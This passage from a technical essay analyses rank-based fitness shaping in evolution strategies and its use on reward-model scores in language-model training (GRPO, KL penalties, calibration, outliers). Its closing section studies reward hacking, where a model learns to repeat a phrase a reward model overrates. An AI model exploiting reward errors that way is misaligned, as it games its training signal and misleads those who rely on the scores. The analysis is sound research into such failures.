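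On such a function, the ranking problem stays the same if the search is ten times closer to the optimum and its step size is ten times smaller. Only the ratio $(m - x^*)/\sigma$ matters, and this ratio forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. If the chain reaches a steady state, $\log\sigma$ changes at a constant average rate per generation, and the logarithm of the distance to the optimum changes at the same rate.

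Toure, Auger and Hansen (2021), in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions*, were the first to complete this argument for strategies with a population and weighted recombination. Their theorem covers smooth scaling-invariant functions with a single optimum, and every increasing transformation of these functions. It does not cover covariance matrix adaptation. It proves only that a constant rate exists, so simulations are needed to determine whether the strategy converges or diverges at that rate.

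None of these convergence results applies to training a language model, which has no step size $\sigma$ to adapt and no single optimum to converge to. The invariance theorem doesn't require an adaptive step size or a single optimum.

### The cost at sharp ridges

Rescaling the fitness cannot help a rank-based optimiser if the contours have an awkward shape. The standard example is a ridge, such as the one that arises when maximising $x_1 - a|x_2|$, where fitness rises slowly along the line $x_2 = 0$ and falls off steeply on both sides. From a point on the ridge, the better points form a wedge covering a fraction $\arctan(1/a)/\pi$ of all directions, which is 25% for $a = 1$ and about 3% for $a = 10$.

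The simplest evolution strategy, the (1+1)-ES, keeps one point and tries one new candidate at a time. It increases $\sigma$ after a success and decreases it after a failure, and these changes cancel out when one candidate in five succeeds. On a steep ridge far fewer succeed, so $\sigma$ shrinks. A smaller $\sigma$ does not widen the wedge of better points, so $\sigma$ keeps shrinking and the search stops at a point that is not an optimum. Glasmachers proved that the search keeps climbing as long as the wedge's fraction exceeds the target success rate. For a target of one fifth, this means $a$ below about 1.38. In simulations with large enough $a$, the algorithm converges prematurely.

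Adapting the covariance matrix solves this version of the problem by stretching the search distribution along the ridge, but it is less reliable when the wedge narrows toward zero as the search approaches the ridge. *Handling Sharp Ridges with Local Supremum Transformations* (Glasmachers, 2014) tested a natural evolution strategy with full covariance adaptation on such a ridge in ten dimensions. The fitness was equivalent to $x_1 - d\,\rho^{1/4}$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the ridge line. Out of 100 runs for each value of $d$, 98 succeeded with $d = 10^3$, 53 with $d = 10^5$, and one with $d = 10^9$.

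His remedy replaces the fitness of each point with the worst fitness in a small neighbourhood, which widens the wedge, and then shrinks the neighbourhood step by step. All 100 runs succeeded at every value of $d$, but each candidate required 21 fitness evaluations. The remedy changes the contours but keeps the invariance, because an increasing transformation of the fitness doesn't change which point in the neighbourhood is worst. It was less reliable when the ridge had a right-angled corner. In that case, 78 runs succeeded at $d = 10^3$, where the unmodified strategy failed every time, and none succeeded at $d = 10^7$.

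Glasmachers notes that many gradient-based methods have similar trouble with ridges, so ranking is not the only cause. The failure also depends on a step size that responds to success. Language-model training with a preset learning rate has no such step size, so the ridge results are weak evidence against ranking reward-model scores.

### The premises in reward-model training

The invariance is valuable in an evolution strategy if each candidate has one definite fitness value, the same $g$ distorts all the values, and the user cares only about where the best point is.

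A reward model gives a response the same score every time, but training changes the language model's parameters, which are judged by their average score over many responses. An increasing function can change which of two averages is higher. Suppose one language model always earns a score of 4, while another earns 0 half the time and 9 the other half. The second has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. After taking the square root of every score, the first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. A method that behaves identically on the scores and on their square roots therefore cannot be maximising the average in both cases.

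Ranking responses within each prompt gives a stronger invariance than the original theorem, which covers a single $g$. Choi and colleagues rank the eight responses to each prompt separately, so their method never compares scores across prompts. The induction therefore still holds when each prompt has its own increasing function, even if those functions change at every training step. The proof also holds with a KL penalty kept separate from the scores, as in GRPO's objective, but subtracting the penalty from each score before ranking would invalidate it.

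An evolution strategy that averages its fitness over prompts lacks this stronger invariance. If one prompt's scores are multiplied by 100, that prompt dominates the average and can change the ranking of the candidates. But the stronger invariance also discards information about the size of score differences. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and the scores differ by 0.02 for the first prompt and by 2 for the second. If the scores are right, people prefer the better response 50.5% of the time for the first prompt and 88% for the second. Ranking gives both differences the same weight, as does standardising.

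*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends the remaining premise, that only the location of the best point matters. It argues that the reward is a tool for finding good responses, so learning it up to a monotone transformation is enough. This is correct for a system that generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. But training produces one set of weights for all prompts, so an update that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another. Whether such an update is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

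### Whether reward models learn only order

In the main argument for ranking reward-model scores, Choi and colleagues reason that training on pairwise choices teaches a reward model which of two responses is better. The sign of a score difference may then be reliable even though its magnitude is often biased, so they conclude that an update should use only the order of the scores.

The premise that only the order of reward-model scores matters is too strong, because the training loss also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time. A score gap of 1 predicts this rate and gives an average loss of 0.582. Doubling the gap keeps the order but raises the predicted rate to 88% and the loss to 0.665, whereas a loss that depended only on order would not change.

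If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the choices determine the scores almost completely. Inverting the model's formula for the probability of a preference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)},$$

the log-odds of the preference. If two sets of scores predict the same probabilities for every pair, all their differences must agree, so the sets can differ only by an added constant. People compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. *Mind the Gap* (2026) derives the corresponding result for training: when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward function minimises the expected loss.

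Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, and the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists requiring the scores to sum to zero as a common choice. Subtracting the group mean makes the scores for one prompt's responses sum to zero. This removes everything the Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary, and any further transformation discards something the choices determine.

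One complication is that the scale of the scores is ambiguous. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the strength of a person's preferences from a temperature $\tau$, which measures how inconsistently they choose. Doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data determine only their ratio. A score gap of 2 could therefore mean a large difference in quality judged erratically or a smaller one judged consistently. If the temperature varied between prompts, the underlying quality would equal the score times an unknown factor for that prompt, plus an unknown constant. Standardising scores within each prompt removes both unknowns, so even this problem does not require ranks.

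Estimating the scale is also harder than estimating the order. For a single labelled pair, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the scores grows. Only conflicting labels keep the gap finite, and a typical pair of responses occurs once in the data, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs. It can because, in the standard design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a small layer computes the score from a language model's internal representation of the response. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that this pooling is limited, since scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. As training moves the language model toward unfamiliar responses, there is less evidence about the size of a gap, and eventually also about its sign.

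### What each treatment of the scores removes

The table shows which treatments leave the update unchanged under each of four changes to the reward model's scores. "Direction only" means that the change to the scores affects the update's length but not its direction, as a change of learning rate would. With a KL penalty, such a change to the scores also shifts the balance between reward and penalty.

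| Treatment of scores | Adding a constant for each prompt | One positive factor for all prompts | A positive factor for each prompt | An increasing function for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | on average only | direction only | no | no |
| Mean-centred | yes | direction only | no | no |
| Mean-centred, then divided by the spread of the whole batch | yes | yes | no | no |
| Standardised | yes | yes | yes | no |
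| Ranked | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entry "on average only" for raw scores follows from the log-derivative identity. The batch's spread is the standard deviation of the centred scores over all prompts, a definition close to the batch option in Hugging Face's library. Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so their standardised rewards are only approximately invariant to scale.

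Ranking is unnecessary for invariance when rewards take only two values, such as right and wrong. Any increasing function of two values just rescales and shifts them, and standardising already removes both changes. Standardising and ranking differ in their invariance only when scores take three or more values, as a reward model's do.

Ranks are therefore worth their drawbacks only if the scores are in the correct order but distorted in a way that shifting and rescaling cannot undo. Even then, ranking replaces the gaps between scores with fixed ones, evenly spaced in the method of Choi and colleagues, and does not recover the undistorted gaps.

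### How reliable the margins are

Calibration tests can show whether reward models have this kind of distortion. A reward model is calibrated on pairs if people prefer the response it favours as often as it predicts, for example in 88% of the pairs for which it predicts an 88% preference.

There is fairly good evidence that score margins carry information. *WildReward* (2026) studied a reward model trained on ordinary users' interactions and used the margin between the preferred and rejected responses as a measure of confidence. Accuracy was higher among pairs with larger margins, so the margin was useful for filtering out uncertain predictions. However, the calibration test first fitted a slope and an offset on half the data, so it supports the relative sizes of the margins but doesn't show whether the raw scale is right. If the scale is wrong, multiplying every score by one common factor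 would correct it without ranking.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of reward models on a standard benchmark and finds that it correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy. More accurate reward models therefore tend to have more trustworthy margins, but high accuracy does not guarantee them. The paper also proves that calibration on smaller sets of items does not imply calibration on complete rankings. A reward model could be calibrated on every pair of responses in a group of eight and still give the wrong probability for a given order of all eight.

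Calibration can vary greatly between models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 26.7% for a baseline model with 32 billion parameters, 10.6% for a reward model that predicts a distribution over quality ratings, and 5.2% for a version with further training. Accuracy also improved, from 70% to 81% and 91%. These figures come from sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they do not directly measure score gaps, but they suggest that poor calibration is a fault of particular models and that better training can reduce it.

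Where margins are wrong, the damage to a policy-gradient update can be considerable. *SWE-RM* (2025) works this out for a reward model whose score $\alpha$ stands for the probability that a software agent's attempt is good. The calibration bias at that score is

$$b(\alpha) = P(\text{good} \mid \text{score} = \alpha) - \alpha,$$

and it multiplies the log-probability gradient of every attempt with that score, so systematic overconfidence pushes the update in a systematically wrong direction. If the true probability is a rising straight-line function of the score, standardising within the group cancels the error. Ranks have an advantage only if the relationship is curved.

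*InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts the curve deviated from a straight diagonal, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. The plots show that ranking changes the scores differently for each prompt, but they cannot show whether the original gaps between scores were wrong. *InfAlign* calls a reward model calibrated when a response's score equals its rank among samples from a reference model, which is a different requirement from correct preference probabilities. Scores that gave the correct log-odds could also produce differently shaped curves, because one prompt may elicit a few excellent answers and many poor ones while another elicits answers of evenly spread quality.

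No increasing function of the score can correct some reward-model errors. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for 24 language models with win rates derived from human votes, and found that the reward model overvalued some of the language models. A bias that adds the same amount to every response from one language model is harmless in GRPO, because all the responses in a group come from the model being trained and subtracting the group mean removes the bias. But if the bias comes from a stylistic habit that only some of the responses share, it changes their order, and ranking keeps the error.

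### When no set of scores fits the preferences

The Bradley–Terry model itself may be wrong. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. When annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others, this condition generally fails, and the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that careful deliberation would give. But a consistent preference for familiar formats satisfies the condition, so a good fit does not rule out bias.

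When the model is wrong, the scores also depend on which pairs the annotators compared, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves. In an extreme case, the choice of pairs can change the order of the responses too. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. A reward model trained only on the first two comparisons ranks the responses A, B, C, while one trained only on the last two ranks them B, C, A. Ranking the scores doesn't correct this, because the order itself depends on which pairs were compared.

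*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to underspecified tasks and different tastes in response style. Standard reward models treat such disagreement as noise. A 60% preference might mean that everyone finds the two responses nearly equal, or that 60% of people strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other. The log-odds are 0.41 in both cases, so even a perfectly calibrated margin measures how many people prefer a response, not how much better it is. Ranking a pair of responses discards this proportion too, so a 51% majority produces the same weights as near-unanimity. Mean-centred scores would give the narrow majority very little influence.

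## The objective that rank weights optimise

Training on raw scores increases the expected score. Rank weights change both the noise in the updates and the quantity that training increases. With linear ranks, that quantity is a win rate, which a language model can raise while its average score falls.

### A target that moves with the search distribution

In the quantile formulation of Ollivier and colleagues, the rewritten fitness $W_\theta(x)$ is the weight $w$ at the quantile of $x$'s fitness under the current search distribution. An algorithm cannot improve $\theta$ by maximising the average of $W_\theta$, because a random draw from the search distribution is equally likely to land at any quantile. The average therefore equals $\int_0^1 w(q)\,dq$ for every $\theta$ and every fitness function, so its gradient is zero.

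The algorithm therefore freezes the rewriting at the current parameters $\theta_t$ and follows the gradient of

$$J(\theta \mid \theta_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[W_{\theta_t}(x)\big],$$

in which only the distribution of $x$ varies with $\theta$. After each step it computes new quantiles. $J$ measures how good the new distribution is by the standards of the old one. A candidate that beats 90% of the population early in a run may be only average later, and its weight falls even though its fitness is the same.

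Ollivier and colleagues proved that the ranked update converges to the gradient of $J$ as the population grows. For large populations, natural evolution strategies and CMA-ES therefore follow the gradient of $J$ rather than that of expected fitness.

### Progress measured in quantiles

Because the objective $J$ changes from step to step, a step that raises it is not necessarily progress. Expected fitness is not a suitable measure of progress either, since an increasing transformation of the scores can turn a gain in the average into a loss. A quantile of the fitness, such as the median, does not have this problem.

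Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, proved that one such quantile never gets worse under the following conditions:

- The best fraction $q$ of candidates all get weight $1/q$ and the rest get zero.
- The population is infinite.
- The search distribution belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the normal distributions, and the update acts on its expectation parameters. For a normal distribution these are the mean and the second moment.
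- The step size is at most 1, where a step of 1 refits the distribution entirely to the selected candidates.

The fitness level that separates the best fraction $q$ from the rest then never falls from one step to the next. With $q = 1/4$, if a quarter of the candidates scored above 5 before a step, at least a quarter do so afterwards. The level can stay the same only if the distribution has stopped changing or if many candidates tie at that level. An earlier result by Ollivier and colleagues covered only infinitesimal steps.

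The proof uses the set $Y$, the best fraction $q$ of points under the old distribution. The weights are $1/q$ on $Y$ and zero elsewhere, so $J(\theta \mid \theta_t)$ is the new probability of $Y$ divided by $q$, which equals 1 before the step. The update maximises a weighted average of two log-likelihoods, one for the whole old distribution and one for its points in $Y$. Akimoto and Ollivier show that this raises $J$ above 1 unless the distribution does not change. More than a fraction $q$ of the new draws then fall in $Y$, so the new threshold is at least as high as the old one.

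With a finite population, the guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows, but the theorem does not include a sufficient population size. A second version allows different step sizes for the mean and the covariance, as in the core update of CMA-ES. Neither version rules out premature convergence, because the quantile can keep improving while the search converges to a poor solution.

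If the weights are instead proportional to raw, non-negative fitness, expected fitness never falls under otherwise similar conditions. The measure of progress therefore depends on the selection rule. The theorem does not cover the linear ranks that Choi and colleagues use, for which the natural measure is a win rate.

### The win rate against the current policy

Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy. Choi and colleagues give the best of $G$ responses an advantage of 2, the worst $-2$, and the others evenly spaced values in between. If $n$ of the other responses in the group outscore response $o$, its advantage is

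$$A(o) = 2 - \frac{4n}{G-1}.$$

The other $G-1$ responses are independent samples from the current policy. Let $p(o)$ be the probability that $o$ outscores such a sample, with ties counting one half. If the ranking breaks ties at random, each of the others finishes above $o$ with probability $1-p(o)$, so the expected value of $n$ is $(G-1)(1-p(o))$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A(o)] = 2 - 4\big(1-p(o)\big) = 4p(o) - 2.$$

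The group size cancels, so a response that wins 90% of its comparisons has an expected advantage of $+1.6$ whether the group contains 2 responses or 64. Larger groups only reduce the noise. The average advantage over the policy is always zero, because two independent samples from the same policy each win half the time.

By the log-derivative identity, the expected update just after sampling is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(4p(o)-2)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big] = 4\,\nabla_\theta \Pr\big(\text{a response from } \pi_\theta \text{ outscores one from } \pi_{\mathrm{old}}\big),$$

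where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. Linear ranks therefore train the model to beat its present self, and the opponent improves after every round.

Other methods use this objective more explicitly. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) samples several attempts from one policy, uses a preference model to compare them, and rewards each attempt with its proportion of wins. When the comparisons come from a single score, linear ranks equal four times this proportion, minus two. The win-proportion method also works when preferences form a cycle and no single score fits them.

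GRPO also optimises a win rate when each group has only two samples. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that standardising two unequal rewards always gives $+1$ and $-1$. The expected advantage is then $2p - 1$, half the value under linear ranks. As the group grows, the expected advantage approaches the score minus the policy's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's scores. Group size therefore changes GRPO's objective but not that of linear ranks.

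Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, defend win rates on principle. They prove that if an evaluation of a model respects both people's preferences and how often each response occurs, it must be an average of some increasing function of the preference probability. Raw rewards meet this standard if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the average reward is then the average log-odds of beating a fixed opponent, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine which increasing function to use.

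Ranking by reward-model score does not quite belong to this family, because it replaces the preference probability with a step from 0 to 1.

### Logarithmic weights

Unless the weights are linear in rank, the expected weight is a nonlinear function of the win rate and depends on the group size. The table compares linear ranks with the logarithmic utilities of natural evolution strategies, multiplied by the group size so that groups of different sizes are comparable.

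| Win rate | Linear ranks, any group size | Logarithmic, groups of 8 | Logarithmic, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.00 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.89 | 2.22 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 2.83 | 6.82 |

In a very large group, the logarithmic weights make a response more likely only if it beats about 70% of the policy's samples. They also separate a response that beats 99% of samples from one that beats 90% far more sharply than linear ranks do. A group of eight makes these distinctions less sharp, because a 90% response comes first less than half the time. More generally, Akimoto and Ollivier describe how the average update with a small population equals that of an infinite population with a different weighting curve. The average weight is still zero in every column, but with logarithmic weights the objective puts most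 of its emphasis on the top of the distribution.

### Two responses under a KL penalty

Suppose first that there is no KL penalty and that the model can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. The highest-scoring response beats or ties with every other, so it always has the highest win rate, and its probability grows to 1. Raw scores lead to the same result, so in this case ranking changes only how training gets there.

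A KL penalty changes the destination. Take a prompt with two possible responses whose scores differ by a gap $d$, and let $a$ be the expected weight of a response before the penalty. Training comes to rest when $a - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for both responses, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi(\text{worse})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{better})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{worse})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a_{\text{better}} - a_{\text{worse}}}{\beta}\right).$$

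With raw rewards the two weights differ by $d$, so training multiplies the reference odds by $\exp(d/\beta)$.

With linear ranks, the better response beats the worse one and ties with itself, so its win rate is $1 - \pi(\text{better})/2$. The worse response can only tie with itself, so its win rate is $\pi(\text{worse})/2$. The two win rates always differ by one half, and the advantages differ by 2. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better response by $\exp(2/\beta)$ for any score gap above zero.

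The table shows these factors for $\beta = 1$. The middle column uses the Bradley–Terry preference probability as the win rate, as in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, multiplied by four to match the scale of the linear ranks.

| Score gap | Raw rewards | Preference probability | Linear ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 7.39 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.52 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.39 | 7.39 |

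The preference probability behaves like raw rewards for small gaps and like ranks for large ones. It limits the influence of a 10-point lead without treating a lead of 0.01 as decisive. Ranks also limit the influence of large leads, but they treat tiny leads as decisive, so they use as much of the KL budget on a trivial improvement as on a large one.

In this example, GRPO's standardised rewards also don't depend on the gap between the two rewards. In large groups, the two advantages differ by $1/\sqrt{\pi(\text{better})\,\pi(\text{worse})}$, which is 2 when the responses are equally likely and larger otherwise.

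The exact factors depend on how the code implements the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun found that the gradient of GRPO's original KL estimator differs from that of the KL divergence, so GRPO in effect penalises the reverse divergence, from the reference model to the trained one. This keeps the probabilities of unlikely responses much higher. With linear ranks, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.04$, the worse response has a probability of about 1%, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ under the exponential formula. The size of the score gap still has no effect.

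Ranking the penalised scores would bring the gap back. Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization*, where they search for several optima at once. They add to each candidate's fitness a bonus for keeping the search distribution spread out, then rank the sums.

The equivalent for a language model is to rank $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Training then reaches equilibrium when these values tie. For two responses whose rewards differ by $d$, this happens when their odds have changed from the reference by a factor of $\exp(d/\beta)$, as with raw rewards. However, the ranking is no longer invariant to monotone transformations of the reward.

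### A safe opening and a risky one

Even without a penalty, ranking can also change which policy training converges to if the model doesn't fully control the outcome. Suppose a response can begin in two ways. Opening A always scores 1. Opening B scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 4. The model currently uses each opening half the time.

Opening A ties with another A and beats B 60% of the time. When the two openings are equally common, A's win rate is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.55$, and its expected advantage under linear ranks is $+0.2$. B's are 0.45 and $-0.2$. A has the higher win rate at every mixture of the two openings, so training ends with a model that always chooses A, and the average score falls from 2.5 to 1.

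The table gives B's expected weight under several rules. A's is the negative of B's. In the last column the top score is 1.1 instead of 10, which lowers B's mean to 0.44 and makes A better on average.

| Rule | B's weight, top score 10 | B's weight, top score 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, mean-centred | +1.50 | −0.28 |
| Standardised, very large groups | +0.40 | −0.59 |
| Linear ranks | −0.20 | −0.20 |
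| Best half, equal weights | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Logarithmic weights, very large groups | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Best fifth, equal weights | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Changing the top score does not affect the result under any of the rank-based rules. Linear ranks always select the opening that wins more often, and logarithmic weights always select the one with the better chance of a top result. A developer who picks a weighting curve therefore also picks an attitude to risk, intentionally or not.

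Standardising can also fail, depending on the group size. B's expected standardised reward is about $+0.20$ with groups of eight but $-0.10$ with groups of two, where standardising is the same as ranking. With groups of two, GRPO would therefore also train the policy away from the better opening.

### Chance that the model can learn to control

The example assumes that the model cannot influence what follows opening B. This is realistic if the outcome depends on a simulated user's reply or on unpredictable tool results. In ordinary text generation, however, much of the randomness comes from the model's own later token choices, which training can change.

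If the model can learn which continuation of B earns 10, the two continuations count as separate responses. The successful one has a win rate of 0.9 and an advantage of $+1.6$, while the failed one has an advantage of $-1.4$, so training makes success after B more common. Linear ranks begin to favour B itself once the success rate passes 50%, whereas raw scores favour it above 10%. If the model learns to avoid B faster than it learns to continue it well while the success rate is between 10% and 50%, B may become too rare for the model to practise.

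Where the chance is truly irreducible, linear ranks may not settle on anything. Consider three openings that each lead to one of three equally likely scores:

- Opening A leads to 2, 4 or 90.
- Opening B leads to 1, 6 or 8.
- Opening C leads to 3, 5 or 7.

Opening A outscores B in five of the nine possible pairings, B outscores C in five of nine, and C outscores A in five of nine. If the algorithm takes very small steps along the natural gradient (the gradient multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix), the mixture of openings keeps circling the point where all three have equal shares, unless it starts at that point. A's mean score is 32, while B and C each have a mean of 5.

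Parameters shared across prompts can have the same effect as irreducible chance. Suppose a stylistic habit raises the response's score by 0.01 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the other 40%. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the habit's effect is effectively random. Linear ranks and standardised scores, when computed within each prompt, both encourage the habit, although it lowers the average score by about 4 points.

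### Noisy returns in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies face the same problem whenever fitness is random. Salimans and colleagues aim to maximise the average return, but they rank the random returns of individual episodes. If each candidate plays one episode, a policy that always earns 1 has a 60% chance of outranking a policy that earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

Ollivier and colleagues treat noise as an extra hidden coordinate of the search space that the search distribution cannot adapt. Their convergence theorem then still holds, but for a different objective. Each candidate's weight becomes the average of the weights for all the ranks its noisy score might earn, which generally makes the weights flatter. A larger population makes the update for this objective more precise but does not undo the flattening.

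If every candidate's score contains independent noise from the same distribution, a candidate with higher true fitness also has a higher win rate, so linear ranks still order the candidates correctly on average. The average order can be wrong only if the shape of the noise differs between candidates, as it does for the safe and risky openings.

Another simple remedy in an evolution strategy is to average several episodes per candidate before ranking. Two episodes are enough in the example, because the risky policy then averages 5 or 10 unless both episodes fail, so it beats the safe policy 64% of the time. With many episodes, the ranking follows the expected return.

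Choi and colleagues' language-model training has no equivalent step. It ranks each response separately, even when two responses share an opening. Scoring the same response repeatedly and averaging the scores would reduce the judge's noise, but not the randomness in how an opening continues. To rank openings by their expected scores, the training would have to sample several continuations of each one and average their scores before ranking.

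### How far the change of objective matters

Ranking changes the objective that an evolution strategy optimises, but this does little harm if fitness is exact and the user wants only the best candidate. For a language model, how often each response occurs also matters. A KL penalty, shared parameters and irreducible chance all make the final frequencies depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which ranking removes.

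It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and without a penalty, every win-rate objective in their family has the same optimal solution. In their experiments, methods that optimise win rates directly did worse than the theory suggests, because the optimisation was difficult. Optimisation success predicted a model's performance better than choices that alter the objective's solution. If ranking makes the updates more reliable, it could therefore improve a model even with a less suitable objective.

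## Robustness to outlying scores

Ranking could make updates more reliable by limiting the influence of a single extreme score. This was an early reason for fitness shaping, and it is a good one in large populations. It applies less well to reward models, because their extreme scores may come from errors that the language model can learn to reproduce.

### The argument in evolution strategies

In *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies*, Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2009) repeated the 2008 argument that extreme fitness values distort the gradient estimate, and warned that the search may then converge too early or become numerically unstable.

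The update formula shows why. Each candidate contributes its noise vector multiplied by its weight. In a space with many dimensions, random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so candidate $i$ accounts for a share of about

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

of the update's squared length. If one weight dwarfs the rest, the update is little more than a jump toward one random candidate, and the other evaluations are wasted.

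There is little evidence that ranks solve this problem. Sun and colleagues gave zero weight to the worse half of the population and increased the weights linearly with rank over the better half. They wrote that rank-based functions had worked best for them, but they used this one weighting function in every experiment and showed no run with raw fitness. Their tests also used standard mathematical functions, where extreme values are real and not measurement errors.

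Salimans and colleagues combined the rank transformation with mirrored pairs, weight decay and changes to the network. Where they introduce the transformation, they don't report a comparison with a run that omits it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, compared that method with a simpler evolution strategy on eight Atari games, with three runs per game. The simpler strategy did significantly better in 9 of the 24 comparisons and worse in 7. Both methods weight candidates by rank, so the results can inform the choice of rank weights but don't show whether ranks work better than raw scores. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with standardised rewards, which shows that an evolution strategy can work without ranks on at least some tasks.

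### One extreme score in a standardised group

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, apply the argument to reward models. They point out that one extreme score shifts the group mean, so the standardised rewards of the other responses may shrink toward zero or get the wrong sign. Among the eight scores used throughout (9.0, 2.1, 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6), the 9.0 gives the second-best response a standardised reward of $-0.11$, which makes that response less likely, although linear ranks would make it more likely. With the other scores fixed, this happens whenever the top score exceeds 6.8, because the group mean then exceeds 2.1.

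A negative weight for the runner-up is reasonable if the 9.0 is right, because the runner-up scored 2.1, below the group's average, and making it less likely can raise the expected score. But if the 9.0 is an accident, the update discourages the best of the other seven responses, whose average score is 1.43.

Standardising does limit the weight of the outlier itself. Let $z$ be the largest standardised reward in a group of $G$. The standardised rewards sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ sum to $-z$. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal, which makes the sum of those squares at least $z^2/(G-1)$. All $G$ squares together sum to $G$, so

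$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad z \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The table gives this limit for three group sizes, along with the top candidate's share of the squared update.

| Group size | Largest possible standardised reward | Top candidate's share at that limit | Top candidate's share under linear ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 88% | 29% |
| 30 | 5.39 | 97% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

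The shares are only rough for language models, since the gradients of different responses to one prompt overlap and vary in length.

In a group of eight, the score of 9.0 already has 98% of the largest possible weight. Raising it to 90 would increase its standardised reward only from 2.60 to 2.65, but would shrink the gap between the second and last responses from 0.59 to 0.05. The update would then treat the other seven responses as nearly identical. In small groups, ranking therefore helps mainly by making the order of those other responses count in the update. In a population of 1,000, it also prevents one candidate from dominating the update.

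Niu and colleagues give two further arguments, both weaker. They reason that the reward model's training loss keeps pushing scores apart without limit, but this is true only where no conflicting labels limit the gap. They also note that ranks spread over the interval from 0 to 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, but standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages have a variance of 1 whether or not the scores were ranked. Ranking does change how that variance is distributed. After standardising, the best of eight evenly spaced ranks has a weight of 1.53, and the best rank in a group of any size stays below $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73.

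### Glitches, excellent responses and exploitable errors

Whether it is good to limit an outlier's weight depends on where the high score came from.

Suppose a software fault gives one response in 10,000, chosen at random, a score of 1,000. The fault hits good and bad responses alike, so over many updates it adds noise without pushing the model in any particular direction. With groups of eight, it spoils one group in 1,250, or about one group every ten training steps at the batch size of Choi and colleagues. In an evolution strategy with a population of 1,000, the fault would occur in about one generation in ten, and without ranks that generation's update would be almost pure noise. The outlier argument fits this case best, and the fault matters much more for the evolution strategy.

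Ranking limits the weight of an outlying response, which slows learning if the response is truly excellent. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, one brilliant response among 63 mediocre ones can have a standardised reward of up to 7.94. Linear ranks with the same overall spread give it 1.71, the same value it would get if it were barely the best.

An exploitable error is a high score for something the language model can repeat, such as using a phrase that the reward model overrates. Ranks offer little protection against such errors, because a response that exploits the error ranks first every time. On the scale of Choi and colleagues, a rare exploit that ranks first in its group of eight has an advantage of 2, compared with at most 2.65 under standardisation. At the same learning rate, ranks would therefore slow its spread by at most about a quarter. They could speed up the spread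 of an exploit that scores only slightly higher than the next-best response.

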